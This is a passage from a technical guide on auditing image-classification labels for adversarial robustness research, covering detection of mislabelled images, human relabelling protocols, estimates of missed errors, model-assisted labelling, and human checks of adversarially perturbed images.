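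Consistent mistakes are harder to find. Volkov and colleagues traced one ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah. It shows a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost the same. If annotators had confused the two species throughout the dataset, a network would learn to predict the wrong label confidently, and the method would not flag these errors.

Another way to find labels that may be wrong is to collect the images that many networks misclassify. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested this on the ImageNet validation set, using the labels by Volkov and colleagues as the reference. By that standard, about 11% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, the share was 61%, but these images include only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. A single ResNet-50 misclassifies a quarter of the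 validation images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. They include nearly two thirds of all the wrong labels, but auditors would have to review about 12,500 images to find them.

### Suspects from adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks tend not to fit labels that contradict those of similar images, so the training images they misclassify are also worth checking for wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues inspected every such image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found label errors in both datasets. Normally trained networks had fitted these wrong labels.

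The usefulness of this signal depends on the dataset and the radius. In the MNIST experiment with random labels, nearly every flagged label was wrong, but the flags caught only about 12% of the wrong labels. On what is probably CIFAR-10, a network trained at an l2 radius of 1 flags about 7,000 images. If training labels are wrong about as often as test labels, at most about 400 of the 50,000 are wrong, so at least 94% of the flagged images have correct labels. At a radius of 0.25, only about 1,400 images are flagged. A network trained at a small radius is therefore a more practical filter, although it may fit more of the wrong labels.

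Zhu and colleagues counted the PGD steps needed to change a network's answer. The count is zero if the network already contradicts the label on the clean image, so low counts include training errors as well as images that are easy to attack. Step counts have an advantage over the training loss when labelling mistakes occur between particular pairs of classes. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed in this way, the loss values of correctly and wrongly labelled images overlapped, but the step counts still separated them fairly well. All these errors were artificial, so the separation may be worse for real mistakes.

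The step count also depends on the step size, the radius and the random starting point. Auditors should use the same settings for every image and average the count over several starts. They should avoid checkpoints from late in training, when the network may have memorised the wrong labels.

Both robust-training signals also pick out rare images with correct labels, such as the hairless cats. Zhu and colleagues automatically replace a label with the network's prediction if the step count is low and the loss is high. If the network classifies a hairless cat as a dog, this would replace a correct label with a wrong one. Deleting the image would be nearly as harmful. People should therefore review images that have a low step count or a training error, which should never be deleted automatically.

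### Relabelling without the old label

Relabelling everything can make a dataset worse. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N, a set of new human labels for the CIFAR-10 training images. About 9% of its three-person majority votes disagree with the original labels, while the original test labels have an estimated error rate below 1%.

Suppose 1% of a dataset's labels are wrong and a panel of three people mislabels 9% of images. When the panel disagrees with a label, the label is wrong only about 9% of the time. If the panel reviews only flagged images, and 60% of those have wrong labels, that figure rises to about 94%. Flagging therefore saves work and makes the panel's verdict more trustworthy. But flagged images are harder than average, so the panel will make more mistakes on them, which is a reason to ask five people instead of three.

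Raters should not see the old label or any model's prediction, because either could influence them. They should choose from the full list of classes, or a sensible part of it if there are hundreds, with extra options for "none of these", "several" and "unclear". Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller instead offered crowd workers the assigned class, the suggested class, both or neither. Experts later reviewed a sample of the same flagged ImageNet images. The crowd workers chose the suggested class for 24.7% of images and the experts for 17.7%. The crowd workers chose "neither" for 6.4% and the experts for 10.6%. People offered only two classes apparently accept a wrong suggestion too easily. The experts also spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 for the crowd workers.

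The auditors should mix in images whose true labels are known, some labelled correctly and some wrongly. These show how often the raters make mistakes, and they keep the raters from assuming that every image is a problem case. For fine classes such as bird species, the raters' expertise matters more than how many of them there are. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels.

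Raters disagree either because the class definition is unclear or because the image is ambiguous. If two raters both see a pickup but assign it to different classes, the auditors should revise the definition and relabel the affected images. If one sees a cat and the other a dog in a blurred photograph, discussion may not help, and forcing them to agree would hide real uncertainty. In the expert review, at least two experts labelled each image and agreed on 77%. All the experts then discussed each remaining image until they reached a single answer. An audit meant to produce soft labels should keep the separate answers given before such a discussion.

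### Correcting, softening or removing

The 54 confirmed problems in the CIFAR-10 test set show why an audit needs more than one remedy. In 18 cases, a majority of workers agreed on the suggested class, so the auditors could correct the label. In 32 cases, no answer had a majority, and a soft label would better reflect the disagreement. In the other 4, most workers chose neither of the two classes they were offered. Such an image may belong to a third class, and the auditors should remove it only if no class fits, not just because it is hard to classify.

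A soft label can come directly from the raters' votes. If four of five people answer "dog" and one answers "cat", the label is 0.8 dog and 0.2 cat. The 0.8 has a standard error of 0.18 with five votes, which would fall to 0.06 with 50. If the raters agree that an image shows a dog but disagree about the breed, the fine label can split its probability among the breeds they chose, while the coarse label stays certain.

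The largest experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-10H, with about 50 human votes for each of the 10,000 test images. By Guo's count, the most common vote differs from the original label for 0.8% of them. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) compared networks trained on these votes with networks trained on one-hot labels and on soft labels averaged over each class. They report that the votes improved accuracy on images from other sources and resistance to adversarial attacks. The study predates AutoAttack, and soft labels can make a network look more robust than it is. The result is encouraging, but someone should repeat it with adversarial training and AutoAttack before anyone treats human soft labels as a defence.

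The auditors should keep the old label, every vote and the reason for each change, so that others can undo a bad correction.

### How many errors the flags miss

Counting the errors among flagged images gives only a lower limit on the total. Auditors need a random sample of the unflagged images to estimate the rest.

Take an invented audit of 50,000 training images. The auditors flag 2,000, and the raters find that 1,200 of these have wrong labels. The other 48,000 images look fine, but the auditors draw 1,000 of them at random, and the raters find 8 errors. That is 0.8%, which implies

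0.008 × 48,000 = 384 errors

among the unflagged images. Eight is a small number, so this estimate is uncertain. The 95% interval, calculated with Wilson's method, runs from roughly 195 to 755.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among flagged images | 1,200 | (counted) |
| Errors among unflagged images | 384 | 195 to 755 |
| Total errors | 1,584 | 1,395 to 1,955 |
| Share of all 50,000 labels | 3.2% | 2.8% to 3.9% |
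| Share of errors that the flags caught | 76% | 61% to 86% |

Without the random sample, the auditors would have reported an error rate of 2.4%. After correcting every error they found, they would still have about 376 wrong labels, or 0.75% of the dataset. A sample four times as large with the same error rate would narrow the interval for the unflagged errors to about 270 to 540. If the 1,000 sampled images had contained no errors, the unflagged images could still contain about 140.

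The raters' own mistakes can distort this estimate badly. If they wrongly rejected 0.5% of correct labels, about five of the eight apparent errors would actually be correct labels. A second group of raters should therefore check every apparent error in the random sample, which takes little work because there are so few.

A real audit can come out much worse than the invented one. Experts who reviewed ImageNet for Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found problems with 41.4% of the flagged labels they checked and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. There are about eight times as many unflagged images, so confident learning flagged only about a quarter of the problems. The researchers raised their estimate of the share of problem labels in the validation set from 6% to nearly 20%.

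Much of that 20% depends on the definition of an error. In more than half of the unflagged problem cases, the image showed the assigned class along with another one. If such images count as correctly labelled, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%. Volkov and colleagues put the error rate at about 12% and report separately that a third of the images show several classes. An error rate is hard to interpret unless the auditors say how they counted images with several classes.

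*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate for POPE, a test that asks vision-language models whether a given object is in an image. The audit checks the questions that nearly all models answer against the label, and uses a control sample to estimate the error rate for the rest. The resulting estimate is that almost one question in ten has a wrong or ambiguous label. The control rate was 5.4%, so about half of the problems could be in questions where the models' answers gave no reason to doubt the label.

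### Using models as labellers

A vision-language model can suggest labels much more cheaply than a person, but its suggestions need checking. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes an earlier relabelling of 625 ImageNet classes. On difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, the annotators accepted it or added it to their own in about half of the cases and rejected it in the rest. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together label better than either alone, but acknowledge that the model's predictions may have influenced the annotators, who could see them while working. Having annotators label each image unaided before showing them the model's suggestion in a second round would reduce this risk.

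Guo measured how well two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, detect wrong labels, counting an image as flagged only if both models marked it as mislabelled. On ImageNet images selected because classifiers failed on them, 86% of the flagged images were mislabelled, and the models found 68% of the wrong labels. On random images, 68% of the flagged images were mislabelled, and the models found 47% of the wrong labels.

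The two models did far worse on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a classifier misclassified them. One person labelled 200 of the photographs without seeing any model's output and found 14 wrong labels. The two models had detected only one of these. Good results on one kind of image don't justify using a model on another, so auditors should test the model on a sample of their own images that people have labelled, and report both the wrong labels it misses and the correct labels it flags.

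The human check has limits too. On images with known answers, Guo's single annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels. The annotator also marked 60 of the 200 ImageNet-A images as unclear. The error rate is 7% if none of those 60 have wrong labels and 37% if all of them do. Guo reports both bounds along with the 10% error rate among the remaining images, which is a good model for other audits.

### Retraining and testing

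To find out whether the corrections helped, the auditors should train the same network on the old and the new labels, with several random starting points for each. If they removed images, they should also train it with the same number of correctly labelled images removed instead. They should report clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at both the best and the last checkpoint.

If the damage from wrong labels is proportional to their number, the NRAT experiments on CIFAR-10 imply that correcting all of the 3.2% of labels found wrong in the hypothetical audit would raise robust accuracy by about 0.2 points at the best checkpoint and 2 points at the last epoch. Differences between repeated runs could easily hide the 0.2-point gain. Auditing a fairly clean training set may therefore improve the reliability of the measurements more than it improves the network.

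The test set needs its own audit. If a photograph of a dog has the test label "cat", a network that correctly answers "dog" is marked wrong before any attack. On CIFAR-10, such labels could lower a good network's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, about as much as the difference between some competing methods.

An uncorrected test set can also hide the benefit of correcting the training set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller compared 34 networks on ImageNet and found that correcting the test labels hardly changed their overall ranking. But the ranking changed greatly on the mislabelled images for which people had agreed on a new label. With the corrected labels, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. This may be because large networks learn the annotators' systematic mistakes. If so, a network trained on corrected labels would not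 learn those mistakes, and would score lower on a test set that still contains them.

Auditors should also check test images that the networks got right, because correcting only the failures can make a model look much better than it is. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that one model failed to classify even after zooming in on many different parts. When Guo added the correct classes to the accepted answers and kept the original labels, the best model's accuracy on the half that comes from ImageNet rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo instead accepted only classes that people had found in the image, and left out images with no such classes, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The stricter scoring removed 13% of the model's earlier successes, because it had received credit for naming objects that weren't there.

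### Checking perturbed images

Once the source labels are reliable, people can test whether the attack changes what the images show. The sample should cover every class and several perturbation radii, and include images the network still classifies correctly. Researchers need perturbed training images saved at several epochs to learn about training, or the output of the test attack to learn about a benchmark.

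One possible design perturbs 50 photographs from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at radii of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, which gives 500 images per radius. If 35 of the 500 images at one radius are invalid, the share is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 10%. Estimates for single classes would be much less certain, since 3 invalid images out of 50 would give an interval of about 2% to 16%.

Each photograph also needs a clean version and preferably another with an equally large perturbation that has no adversarial effect, such as the upside-down perturbations that Elsayed and colleagues used. No rater should see more than one version of the same photograph, because remembering the clean version would make the perturbed one easier to recognise. All versions should appear at the same size, in random order and without a time limit.

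The raters should come from outside the research team, unlike the three in the Bartoldson study, and should not know the network's answer, the original label or which images are perturbed. They choose a class or "unclear" and rate their confidence. Without the "unclear" option, people have to guess, and a guess looks the same as real recognition of the original class. The confidence ratings help to separate images that still obviously show a dog from those in which people can only just make one out.

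For each photograph, the researchers compare the answers for the clean and perturbed versions using the total variation distance, counting "unclear" as a class. Some distance will appear by chance. If 90% of people see a dog and 10% a cat in both versions, two groups of ten will still differ by 0.10 on average. The researchers can measure this effect by having two separate groups label some of the clean images.

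Researchers should decide what counts as an invalid image before they look at the raters' answers. They might call an image invalid if at least 80% of raters name the original class for the clean version and fewer than half do so for the perturbed one. The 80% threshold keeps photographs that were already ambiguous from counting against the attack. Researchers should report separately how many invalid images have a new majority class and how many no longer clearly show any class.

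### What to do with invalid examples

A list of invalid training images is of limited use because the next epoch produces new perturbations, but the sample can guide changes to training. If most of the invalid images come from a few classes or only from the largest radius, the simplest remedy is a smaller radius for those classes or for the whole dataset. If people mostly become less certain without changing their answer, soft labels are a better choice. A few hundred perturbed validation images with human labels would also be a better target for choosing a teacher network's temperature and mixing weight than the inherited labels that Dong and colleagues used.

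Researchers can also add the saved images to the training set with their new human labels. They should not label an invalid image with the class the network predicts, because people often see something else or nothing recognisable.

In a benchmark, each network faces its own perturbations, so the organisers can't remove the same invalid images for everyone. Suppose network A withstands the attack on 7,000 of 10,000 test images and network B on 7,100. Raters then find 700 invalid images among A's failures and 200 among B's. Without these images, A scores 7,000 out of 9,300, or 75.3%, and B scores 7,100 out of 9,800, or 72.4%. Removing the invalid images therefore puts A ahead, although B scored higher on the full test set.

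Publishing both scores lets readers see why the order changed. The score on all images is comparable with older results and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what the images show. The score on valid images is closer to what robust accuracy should measure, but it depends on the raters, and teams could inflate it by too readily calling their network's failures invalid. Benchmark organisers should therefore publish the removed images, their number and the individual votes along with both scores. They should also have raters check attacked images that the network classified "correctly", since some of those may show a different class as well.

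### From symptom to remedy

The same symptom can have several causes, so the test in the third column should come before the remedy.

| Symptom | Likely label failure | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network that has not seen the image confidently contradicts its label | Source label error, or an unusual view | Several people relabel it without seeing the old label | Correct the label if it is wrong |
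| An adversarially trained network does not fit the label, or a few PGD steps change its answer | Source label error, or a rare image with a correct label | The same, with similar images for comparison | Correct a wrong label; keep a rare image and look for more like it |
| People disagree about the clean image | Ambiguous image or unclear definition | Ask the raters for their reasons and collect more votes | Soft label for an ambiguous image; new definition for an unclear class |
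| People agree on the clean image but not on the perturbed one | Semantic shift | Compare with harmless perturbations of the same size | Soft label or smaller radius |
| People see a new class in the perturbed image | Semantic shift that makes the image invalid | Repeat with raters from outside the team | Smaller radius or new label in training; two scores in a benchmark |
| Robust accuracy falls late in training | Memorised wrong labels, or a cause unrelated to labels | Retrain without the suspect images, then without an equal number of others | Early stopping; correct the labels if only the first run helps |
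| The network is fragile although its labels are right, and its classes group unlike things | Coarse labels | Train on finer classes and attack the merged outputs | Finer labels, from existing data, clustering or annotators |
| Nearly all networks fail on the same test image | Wrong test label, or a hard image | Relabel it along with images that the networks get right | Correct the test set and publish old and new scores |
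| Readers find a rewritten text harmless although its inherited label is "harmful" | The rewrite changed the meaning | People label the rewrite without seeing the original | Use the new label |
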